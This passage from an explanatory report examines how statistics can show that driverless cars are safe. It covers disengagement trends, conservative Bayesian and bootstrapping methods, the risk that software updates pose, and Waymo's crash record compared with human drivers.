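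Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA at about the same time, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight computer that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, or one failure per ten billion hours on average. Testing one computer until it first failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 at once would take 114 years. They also examined whether debugging could shorten the wait. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to this trend and generously assumed that it would continue indefinitely. The programmers would then have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. For the other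 five programs in the experiment, that last search would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Testing software faster than real time helps only when the software handles inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each input takes a tenth of a second to test, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten a second needs more than a million years. A driverless car belongs in the second group because of its cameras.

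All these projections assume that each repair succeeds. In practice a fix sometimes adds a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that, for a critical system, an assessor who cannot rule this out should treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last change. The case for this is stronger for a neural network, because engineers usually fix one by retraining it, and the changed weights also affect how it handles situations it used to get right.

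### The trend in handovers to a human driver

Fatal crashes are too rare to show a trend, so people look at a more frequent event, the *disengagement*, in which control passes from the car to the safety driver during testing. Either the car detects a problem and alerts the driver, or the driver takes over unprompted. Companies log each disengagement, and California's testing rules required them to report these events every year. The published figures mostly improved.

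Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo had reported over 51 months. The models' forecasts disagreed at first, and most proved consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic when checked against later disengagements. Correcting for these errors brought the forecasts closer together. The best final estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, which a company could use to plan its testing.

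The number of disengagements, or times the safety driver takes over, is a poor basis for a safety claim, as Zhao and colleagues argued in 2020. It depends on the driver as well as the car. It includes times when a nervous driver takes over though nothing is wrong, and omits dangerous moments that an inattentive driver misses and that happen to end well. As the car improves, drivers may trust it more and watch the road less, so disengagements can fall partly because drivers notice fewer problems. A company that knows the public is comparing these figures also has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over.

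Even a perfect log of disengagements would not measure how dangerous a car is. An update could halve the number of times the car gets stuck behind delivery vans but double the chance that it fails to see a pedestrian at night. Because the car gets stuck far more often than it misses a pedestrian, disengagements would fall by nearly half even though the car had become more dangerous.

The trend is also weakest as evidence about the latest version, which matters most. A growth model with an excellent forecasting record can still be wrong about the latest update, because the update may have broken the pattern without yet causing a failure that reveals it. To project a trend safely, a company would need good reason to believe that every update makes the car safer. Zhao and colleagues know of no sound argument for that, though they think restrictions on how the networks are trained might one day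 support one. In the meantime, a carefully cleaned log could still contribute to an assessor's prior confidence, which is the probability, before road testing, that the car already meets its goal.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the death rate is constant, that miles are independent, that the test roads represent the roads the car will use, and that someone notices every failure. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a driverless car, and some cause much larger errors than others.

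Software updates are the most obvious reason the death rate may not stay constant. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that each update potentially invalidates earlier experience, as does each change in the car's surroundings, and updates may come weekly. When the rate changes from mile to mile, the chance of no deaths becomes e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)), so a test with no deaths sets an upper limit only on the average rate over the whole test. That average overstates the present danger if the car has steadily improved, and hides the increase if last week's update made the car worse. An assessor who counted only the miles since the last weekly update would have about 420,000 miles from RAND's hypothetical fleet, which supports a limit of 7 deaths per million miles, some 650 times the human rate.

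Discarding all earlier miles is too strict when an update is small. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant if an unchanging conventional safety system catches most of the neural networks' errors. They call this a first approximation, because a retrained network makes different errors and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

Independence fails when one cause produces several deaths. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a faulty update or a sudden snowstorm can affect hundreds of them at once. Nobody knows how strongly failures of real driverless cars cluster, but suppose, for illustration, that deaths come in groups of five. At the human death rate there would be a fifth as many fatal incidents, and the chance of none in 275 million miles would be e^(−0.6), or 55%, compared with 5% if deaths were independent. To restore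 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive five times as far, nearly 1.4 billion miles.

Unrepresentative roads can be just as misleading. Suppose a car never kills anyone in ordinary weather but kills at 100 times the human rate in heavy snow. If heavy snow makes up 1% of its driving in service, its overall death rate equals that of human drivers. If the maker avoids bad weather and heavy snow makes up only 0.1% of the test, the car has a 74% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. More miles in the same conditions would not help much. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 therefore requires the test to cover the relevant situations, including hazardous ones that nobody has yet identified. A maker can plan its routes to include known hazards in the right proportions, but it cannot check the proportions of the unknown ones.

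People rarely overlook a death, so the last assumption matters more for less serious events. If records capture only a fraction q of failures, the distance required with no recorded failures grows to 3 ÷ (qp). The estimates Kalra and Paddock use imply that about half of American crashes go unreported, which would double the required distance for a car whose maker relied on the same kind of reporting. Driverless cars record their own journeys and should miss fewer crashes, but a car that brakes sharply and causes two others to collide behind it may not record the crash, because neither car hit it.

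Safety drivers create a harder problem, because their job is to prevent the failures that the test is supposed to count. After each takeover, engineers have to work out whether the car would have hit someone if the driver had done nothing. They usually simulate the next few seconds, including how any pedestrians and other drivers would have reacted. If the simulation wrongly shows the car stopping in time, engineers will record a potentially fatal failure as a safe mile.

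## Adding engineering evidence to road miles

The figure of 275 million death-free miles is calculated as if the assessor knew nothing about the car except its driving record. The maker knows much more before the car first drives on a public road. Its engineers have reviewed the design and driven many miles in simulation, and they may have added an emergency brake that works without neural networks. An assessor can include this knowledge in a Bayesian prior.

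A complete prior gives a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody knows enough to supply one. An engineer may have good reasons to be 90% sure that a car is very safe, but no idea whether the car is slightly or extremely dangerous if that belief is wrong. Supplying the missing probabilities with a convenient distribution, such as the uniform or Jeffreys prior, is risky when a test produces no deaths, because the result then depends heavily on which distribution the assessor picked.

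### The worst case that fits the evidence

*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses only the beliefs an assessor can justify and assumes the worst about everything else. Strigini and other researchers developed it for systems such as nuclear protection software. The version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars needs four numbers:

- ε is the engineering goal, the death rate per mile that the developers tried to achieve.
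- θ is the prior confidence that the car already meets this goal.
- p is the death rate that the maker wants to claim after the test. It is usually less strict than the goal.
- A floor of 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile represents the best that any real car could do, since a tyre can burst at speed however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after n miles without a death. A car with a death rate of x per mile completes those miles without a death with probability e^(−xn), so a death-free record favours low rates over high ones. The chosen prior weakens that effect as much as the stated beliefs allow.

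The probability θ that the car meets its goal could lie anywhere between the floor and ε. The worst case puts all of it at ε, where a car that meets the goal is least likely to have finished the test without killing anyone. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could lie anywhere above ε. The worst case puts all of it just above p, because any of it between ε and p would support the claim, and a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone during the test.

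The worst prior therefore has just two points, and Bayes' theorem gives the confidence in the claim:

C = θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Solving for n gives the distance needed to reach a chosen confidence c:

n = ln[(c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

### From 275 million miles to 69 million

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. They are 90% confident that they have achieved it. The maker wants to claim, with 95% confidence, only that the car is as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The distance is

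n = ln(19 × 1/9) ÷ (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) = 0.747 ÷ (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

If engineers have equally good evidence for 1,000 car designs, then in the worst case 900 of them meet the goal exactly and 100 are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. After 69 million miles each, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones have caused no deaths. So 893 of the 940 designs with a clean record, or 95%, are good. This share is high even though the test removed only about half of the bad designs, because there were few bad designs to begin with.

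If the developers are only 10% confident, 900 of the 1,000 designs are bad, and the test has to remove nearly all of them. This takes 476 million miles, after which about 95 good designs and five bad ones remain. Weak evidence therefore requires a much longer test than the classical 275 million miles. The two methods roughly agree when the prior confidence is 50%, and at 95% the developers need no road test because they already have the confidence they wanted.

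The required distance depends much less on how ambitious the safety goal is. If the developers are 90% confident that the car is ten times safer than human drivers, rather than 100 times, the distance rises only from 69 million miles to 76 million. To support a claim that the car is as safe as human drivers, an assessor would do better to seek strong evidence for a moderate goal than weak evidence for a very ambitious one.

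Stricter claims still take a very long time to support. With 90% confidence in the hundredfold goal, a maker needs about 760 million death-free miles to claim a tenfold improvement on human drivers, compared with 2.75 billion under the classical rule. It needs 6.9 billion to claim a fiftyfold improvement and 62 billion to claim a ninetyfold one. The last figure is more than twice the classical requirement for the same claim, because a car at the goal and a car just short of the claim would have almost the same record.

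No number of miles can support a claim that the death rate is below the goal, ε. The assessor has said only that a good car's rate is at or below ε, so it may be exactly ε, and the worst-case prior gives no probability to anything lower. Bayes' theorem cannot then raise the probability of a lower rate above zero. This limit would be absurdly pessimistic after trillions of death-free miles. An assessor with separate evidence for a lower rate could add that belief to the prior, and the method would then support a stronger claim.

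### What one death does

A single death changes the worst-case prior. The probability of exactly one death in n miles is proportional to xe^(−xn), where x is the death rate per mile, so it is tiny when x is tiny. Of the death rates that meet the car's goal, the floor of 10⁻¹⁵ now fits the record worst. The worst-case prior therefore assumes that a car meeting its goal has a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ instead of ε. The table applies Zhao and colleagues' formula to the claim that the car matches human drivers, with 95% final confidence.

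| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 80% | 144 million | 1.63 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| 95% | none | 1.49 billion |

If a company with 90% prior confidence completed its 69 million miles and a death occurred soon afterwards, it might attribute the death to bad luck. It would still have to drive about 1.49 billion more miles without another death to make the same claim again. By then, its prior confidence would make little difference.

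These requirements are probably too strict. The classical test that allows one death requires 435 million miles, and much of the difference comes from the floor, which nobody can estimate well. Raising the floor from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² cuts the requirement at 90% prior confidence from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million. An assessor who uses the method after a death needs to justify the floor as carefully as the goal, although the floor has no effect on the result before any death occurs.

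The worst-case prior also depends on which measure is being assessed. Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who finds the worst prior for one measure and reuses it for another will err towards optimism. Suppose a regulator cares about the expected death rate, which is the average over all the death rates the car might have. With 90% confidence in the hundredfold goal, about 3.6 million death-free miles are enough to bring the worst-case expected rate down to the human level. There could still be a 4% chance that the car is 26 times more dangerous than human drivers. A regulator who wants to minimise expected deaths might accept this, but one who wants 95% confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers would require 69 million miles. Salako and Muhammad show that logs that do not distinguish one kind of failure from another can cause a similar error.

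### Extending the driving step by step

RAND's imagined fleet of 100 cars would take more than three years to drive even 69 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose that makers start with a smaller claim than a death rate, namely that their fleet will probably get through a limited period, such as the next year, without a mishap. If it does, the record supports a claim about a longer period or a larger fleet. They call this *bootstrapping*, and many driverless-car companies already expand in this way without doing the mathematics.

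In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability P that the self-driving system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. A faultless system never fails, so the chance of a safe future is at least P. A faulty system might fail at any rate. The most damaging rate for the prediction is low enough for the fault to have stayed hidden so far, but high enough for it to appear in the next period. If a faulty system had a chance y of surviving the past, and the future period is k times as long as the past one, the chance of a safe future is

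R = [P + (1 − P)y^(k+1)] ÷ [P + (1 − P)y]

with y set to whatever value makes R smallest. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives further worst-case results for future operation without failure.

Suppose P is 92% and the maker wants the system to drive another five times the distance it has already covered. Of 1,000 such systems, 920 are faultless, and in the worst case 55 of the 80 faulty ones have had no failures so far. Only about nine of those 55 will also get through the additional driving without a failure. The chance that a system with a clean record will keep it is therefore 929 out of 975, or 95%. An assessor who knew nothing about the system would put the chance at only one in six.

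P. Bishop and colleagues calculate that, for a 95% chance of safe future driving, a prior confidence of 82% justifies driving as far again as the vehicle has already driven safely. A prior confidence of 92% justifies five times that distance, and 93% justifies ten times. To justify a hundred times the distance, the assessor must already be almost 95% confident, so the safe driving adds very little.

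Bloomfield and Rushby use a multiplier of ten to show how this could lead to ultra-high dependability. All the copies of a product may together need to run for a billion hours over their lifetime, but the few in service in the first year might run for only 100,000. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing are enough to support that first year. Each safe period then supports another with ten times as many hours, so five periods, including the first year, take the total past a billion hours.

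A growing fleet uses up these hours quickly. If the number of cars stays constant and k is five, two safe months justify the next ten. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total driving grows with the square of time, and a safe year justifies only the next

√(5 + 1) − 1 = 1.45 years

In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company tests five vehicles for two years, which would justify operating the same five for another ten years. If it then adds ten vehicles a month, the justified period drops to ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year would keep that period above 15 months. Such calculations could help a regulator decide how fast a company may expand.

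### Who bears the early risk

In *SCSC Talk* (2022), Koopman rejects bootstrapping by miles, arguing that it exposes other road users to undue risk while evidence of the cars' safety is still missing. He makes the same objection to releasing software updates in phases. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he calls "safety testing" without a driver unsafe and concludes that bootstrapping cannot fix this. He proposes building confidence step by step on the safety case, the structured argument that the car is acceptably safe, rather than on accumulated test miles.

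Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman's criticism applies to bootstrapping from test miles alone, and that he accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence. They agree that early users face a greater risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable in every period. They compare this with the British principle that an operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

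The two sides are further apart than this reply suggests. In his talk, Koopman also rejects "probably perfect" arguments, while Bishop and colleagues start from a high probability that the system has no dangerous fault. Whether the early risk is tolerable also depends on how it compares with the risk from human drivers. At 30 mph, Bloomfield and Rushby's first 100,000 hours are 3 million miles, over which human drivers would have about a 3% chance of killing someone. A 95% chance of a safe year therefore allows the cars to be more dangerous than human drivers during that year, and the maker would need about 97% to avoid this. Koopman's objection is strong against a company that chooses the usual 95% out of habit, but weaker if the company derives the figure from the risk people already face.

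Cars on public roads also fit the method less well than vehicles in a mine or a factory. Bishop and colleagues do not expect anyone to have substantial confidence that such a car has no dangerous faults, so they suggest using confidence that its accident rate is below some very low limit instead. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants a 90% chance of no accident during early tests. This justifies driving three times as far as before, so the test could go from one car to three after a month. But the approximation holds for only about the first million kilometres (620,000 miles), because beyond that the chance of an accident at the permitted rate is no longer negligible.

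A single mishap also reduces P to zero, since it proves that the system has a fault. Setting P to zero is reasonable during early tests, when a car that met its target would almost certainly have caused no deaths, but it makes no sense for a large fleet. A car that kills one person per ten billion miles has a 10% chance of doing so within its first billion miles and a 50% chance within seven billion. Bishop and colleagues have yet to extend their method to the long period when some deaths have occurred, but too few to measure the rate.

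### When the software or the city changes

The calculations so far assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. In practice a maker updates the software and moves into new cities, and it would like to carry its safety record across. Zhao and colleagues treat both cases with the same formula. Let φ be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, or that the car is no more dangerous in the new city. If the car drives a miles without a death before the change and b miles after it, the worst-case confidence that it now meets the claim p is

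C = G ÷ [G + (1 − θ)e^(−p(a+b)) + (1 − φ)e^(−pb)], where G = (θ + φ − 1)e^(−ε(a+b))

Suppose the old version has just driven the 69 million miles that gave 95% confidence in it, and θ is still 90%. The formula gives the number of further death-free miles the new version needs to reach the same confidence.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
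| 99% | 19 million |
| 95% | 73 million |
| 90% | 117 million |
| 80% | 177 million |

Zhao and colleagues put the last figure at around 170 million miles. This seems paradoxical, because the new version can draw on the old version's record and is probably no worse, yet it needs more than twice the 69 million miles that the old version needed with no earlier record.

The reason is that engineers had evidence directly supporting 90% confidence in the goal for the old version, but the assessor knows only how the new version compares with the old one. The next table shows the worst case at 80% for 1,000 imaginary pairs of versions.

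| What might be true | At the start | After 69 million old miles | After 177 million new miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions meet the goal | 700 | 695 | 682 |
| Both are slightly worse than human drivers | 100 | 47 | 7 |
| The old version is almost perfect and the new one is slightly worse than human drivers | 200 | 200 | 29 |

The new version meets the goal in only 700 of the 1,000 pairs, so the assessor's initial confidence in it is 70%, not 90%. The old version's driving does not reduce the 200 pairs in the last row, because an almost perfect old version would have produced the same clean record. Only driving the new version can reduce them. If engineers can repeat the design checks on the new version and again justify 90% confidence that it meets the goal, it would need no more than 69 million miles, even if the assessor ignored the old record.

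More driving by the old version therefore helps only up to a point. At 80% confidence, the new version needs at least about 160 million miles of its own, however far the old one has driven. If the old version drove 10 billion miles without a death, the requirement would rise to about 258 million. Such a record would be stronger evidence that the old version was almost perfect than that it merely met the goal, and the worst case assumes that the new version is not almost perfect.

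Frequent updates make high confidence harder to keep. If a company updates its cars weekly and is 99% confident that each update does no harm, then after a year it can be only 59% confident that none of the 52 updates did harm, assuming the judgements are independent.

Updates sometimes make cars worse. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a Waymo release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses. After the change, the software in some cars that had stopped for a school bus determined that they were in its way, and the cars drove on while its stop arm was still out. The report covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 traffic citations but no collisions, so a statistical test that counted only deaths would not have detected the problem. Waymo found the first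 known case through field monitoring on 22 September and sent out a correction in November.

The problem continued after the correction. In January 2026, a remote worker wrongly told another Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals, and the car passed the bus while it was loading children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

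Waymo had similar trouble with freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that by 29 June 2026 Waymo had updated every driverless car to recognise construction zones better. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight more cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, and three cars entered closed lanes a few days later. California barred the company's cars from its freeways that month, and Waymo issued two further recalls within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). These cases show that a company cannot assume 99% confidence in an update just because its engineers meant it as an improvement, though they don't show what share of all updates do harm.

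A change of surroundings may be easier to judge, because an assessor can measure weather and traffic. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and continues into spring and summer with the same software. They count failures per scenario (a short sequence of traffic events) rather than deaths per mile. In their example, 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer scenarios are hazardous, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no worse. They also assume 80% confidence, separately for each season, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues had no such separate belief about their new version.

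Suppose an assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in this claim without using winter evidence, or 89.9% confident after adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. More winter driving adds almost no further confidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. These figures may be somewhat optimistic. With no winter record, the two-point formula gives 82.7% instead of 84.4%, and the paper omits the proof that might explain the difference. The example also leaves out software updates, which the researchers plan to study later.

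### Where 90% confidence could come from

These savings depend on prior confidence. If it is below about 50%, the conservative method requires more driving than the classical one. So what could justify 90% confidence in a car that depends on neural networks?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor start with the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that proved free of safety faults after long use, then lower it to allow for doubts about the data. Driverless cars have no such history yet. Laplace's simple rule gives a sense of how much they would need. If all m earlier designs turned out well, the chance that the next one will too is (m + 1) ÷ (m + 2), which reaches 90% after eight designs. Confirming with 95% confidence that each of the eight was ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion death-free miles per design, or 22 billion in total. Waymo reports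 200 million miles, less than 1% of that total.

Experience with conventional software is another reason to be modest about claims of dependability. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both systems had gone through expensive development and checking.

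In aviation, prior confidence in a system comes mainly from understanding its design, but Bloomfield and Rushby rule out this source for neural networks. Simulated driving can add confidence, but only to the extent that the simulator resembles real traffic.

Zhao and colleagues hope that a relatively simple safety system without neural networks, such as one that brings the car to a stop, could be verified by conventional methods and support strong prior confidence in the whole car. Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a truck in a mine, where braking whenever a lidar detects an obstacle may deal with most dangers. They doubt it for public roads, because dangerous situations in traffic can be hard to detect and harder to resolve, and a car that stops at every possible threat would be too slow for passengers to use. Engineers also cannot measure the safety system's effectiveness once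 and apply the result to every car, because it depends on which of the neural networks' mistakes the system has to catch.

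## What commercial robotaxi fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to Waymo's published safety data. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have needed more than 12 years to drive that far, and Waymo now adds about 50 million miles every three months. These miles are enough to show that its cars injure people less often than human drivers do in the same places, but too few to show much about deaths. A low overall injury rate can also hide a specific fault, such as the cars' long-running problem with school buses.

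### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Companies that run automated cars on American public roads must report crashes to NHTSA under a 2021 rule called the Standing General Order. Waymo takes its crash counts from these reports and its mileage from its own records. The mileage records cover 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

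The human figures come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways, where its cars have driven little without a human driver, and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The human benchmark depends heavily on location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

The Waymo and human figures both include every vehicle involved in a crash, whoever was at fault. The researchers raise the human injury figure because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. They don't adjust the figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries because they lack a good estimate of how many go unreported, and Waymo thinks this probably favours the human drivers.

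The method first appeared in a peer-reviewed journal when the fleet was much smaller. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Over the 7.1 million miles they studied, Waymo had three injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 20. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that a second peer-reviewed study covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries.

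The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of crash rates for automated cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They decided that 22% would or might have been reported. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

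The table combines the two sets of results. Waymo publishes rates and percentages and shows its intervals only as error bars, so the counts and intervals in the table are calculated from its rates and mileage. The first row is calculated the same way from the IIHS figures.

| Outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash worth reporting to police (IIHS, 50 million miles) | 200 | 64 | 68% (59–75%) |
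| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 286 | 13 | 95% (92–98%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals account only for chance, which clearly does not explain the results. Even at the pessimistic end of the interval in the last row, Waymo's cars are in fewer than a sixth as many serious crashes as human drivers.

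The improvement varies widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human-driven cars did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second finding is evidence against the suspicion that Waymo's cars brake so abruptly that people drive into them.

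*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar pattern across all the American operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were rear-ended. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

### Objections to the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes drunk or exhausted people and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance data do allow a comparison with newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The age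 of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

The choice of area has a larger effect. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two studies measure different kinds of crash over different years. IIHS also used the whole urbanized area as its benchmark without weighting it towards the busy districts where Waymo drives, which probably accounts for some of the gap. Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is still 66% below the human rate in Phoenix, which is an unfairly strict benchmark.

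A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has no one inside to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty automated car, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of those involving human drivers. Waymo responds that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes that deploy airbags have fallen about as much as crashes that cause injuries.

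By a rough calculation, if all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries as often as those of Jang's occupied cars, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 72%. Also dropping the correction for unreported human crashes would lower it to 59%, which would still leave Waymo with a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers.

Critics also point out that the company supplies the data. Companies must by law report crashes, and NHTSA can act against a company that leaves any out. They report mileage voluntarily, and IIHS had to rely on Waymo's figures. Companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. When Jang used a language model to analyse the descriptions, it identified only seven of 26 crashes in which the points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. At least 20 of 112 descriptions of crashes in which an airbag opened did not mention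 the airbag. These problems weaken studies that depend on the descriptions more than they weaken Waymo's own comparison, which mostly uses separate fields for injuries and airbags.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers omits some kinds of harm. It leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped cause but in which nothing touched the car, because police records treat human drivers the same way. According to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* on thevergetoday.pages.dev, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. The crash statistics do not include this incident because there was no collision.

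The roads also limit the conclusion, because none of the five areas gets much snow and the benchmark covers only surface streets. Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for advice, which the company defends as part of the design from the beginning, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together.

The miles also pool many versions of the software. Waymo replies that splitting them by version would leave too little data for each, and that most of the miles are recent. The fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, so more than 60% of the total did come in the following year.

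But the pooled record cannot show whether the latest version is as safe as earlier ones. At Waymo's current pace, a version that stays in service for a month covers about 17 million miles. At the fleet's overall rate of serious-injury crashes, it has an 83% chance of having none in that time. If an update doubled that rate, the chance would still be 68%, so a month without such a crash would be the most likely result either way.

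### Deaths

At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If we instead count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash, the rate is 1.69 per 100 million miles and the expected number of vehicles is 4.6.

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Its "serious injury or worse" category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it has confirmed in that category were fatal. At least one was fatal, a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, according to an incident tracker on humanoidliability.pages.dev.

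A fleet with the human rate of fatal crashes would have a 6% chance of being in no more than one over this distance, and a 33% chance of being in no more than three. One fatal crash would therefore be fairly good evidence that Waymo is safer, while three would be hardly any evidence. To show with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is below the national one, a test planned in advance would need 281 million miles with one fatal crash, or 459 million with three. Waymo should reach 459 million miles in mid-2027. Even then the comparison would be rough, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads.

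Nobody could reasonably blame a stationary, empty car for the San Francisco death, but the benchmark also includes human drivers who did nothing wrong. If an assessor counts this one death, Zhao and colleagues' conservative method can require more than 20 times as many miles.

The stricter targets are still far off. At about 200 million miles a year, Waymo would need more than 130 years to drive the 27.5 billion miles without a death needed to demonstrate a hundredfold improvement. A fleet five times as large would need 27 years.

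There are good reasons to expect fewer deaths with Waymo's cars, since they obey speed limits and are never driven drunk. But three serious crashes are too few to show how many fewer, so the 95% drop in serious injuries doesn't establish that deaths have fallen by the same proportion.

### Companies that publish less

Almost everything known about the crash rates of driverless cars comes from Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that the other companies release little or no mileage data, and no national rule requires them to publish it. Without mileage, a crash count is nearly useless as a measure of safety. For example, IIHS counted ten crashes worth reporting to the police for Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon. Human drivers have about four such crashes per million miles, so ten would be about half the human rate if Zoox had driven 5 million miles, but two and a half times the human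 rate if it had driven 1 million.

The IIHS study does not cover Tesla's robotaxi service, which began in June 2025, after the study period. NHTSA's order also does not apply to the fleets that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide operate in China. Comparing any of these companies' records with Waymo's would require crash reports that use the same definitions, as well as total mileage.

Researchers can learn something without mileage data by comparing the mix of crashes, as Jang did, but the American data are mostly about Waymo. Its cars account for 79% of the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 that Jang studied. Companies also record driverless crashes differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of driver, whereas Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi business, entered a remote operator. A researcher who keeps only the crashes marked "none" gets 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies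 combined.

Waymo's good safety record is not evidence that another company's cars are safe, because those cars have different sensors, software and staff. A company that publishes no safety data may have a safe fleet, but outsiders cannot tell.

### The school buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Other drivers must stop and wait because children may cross the road.

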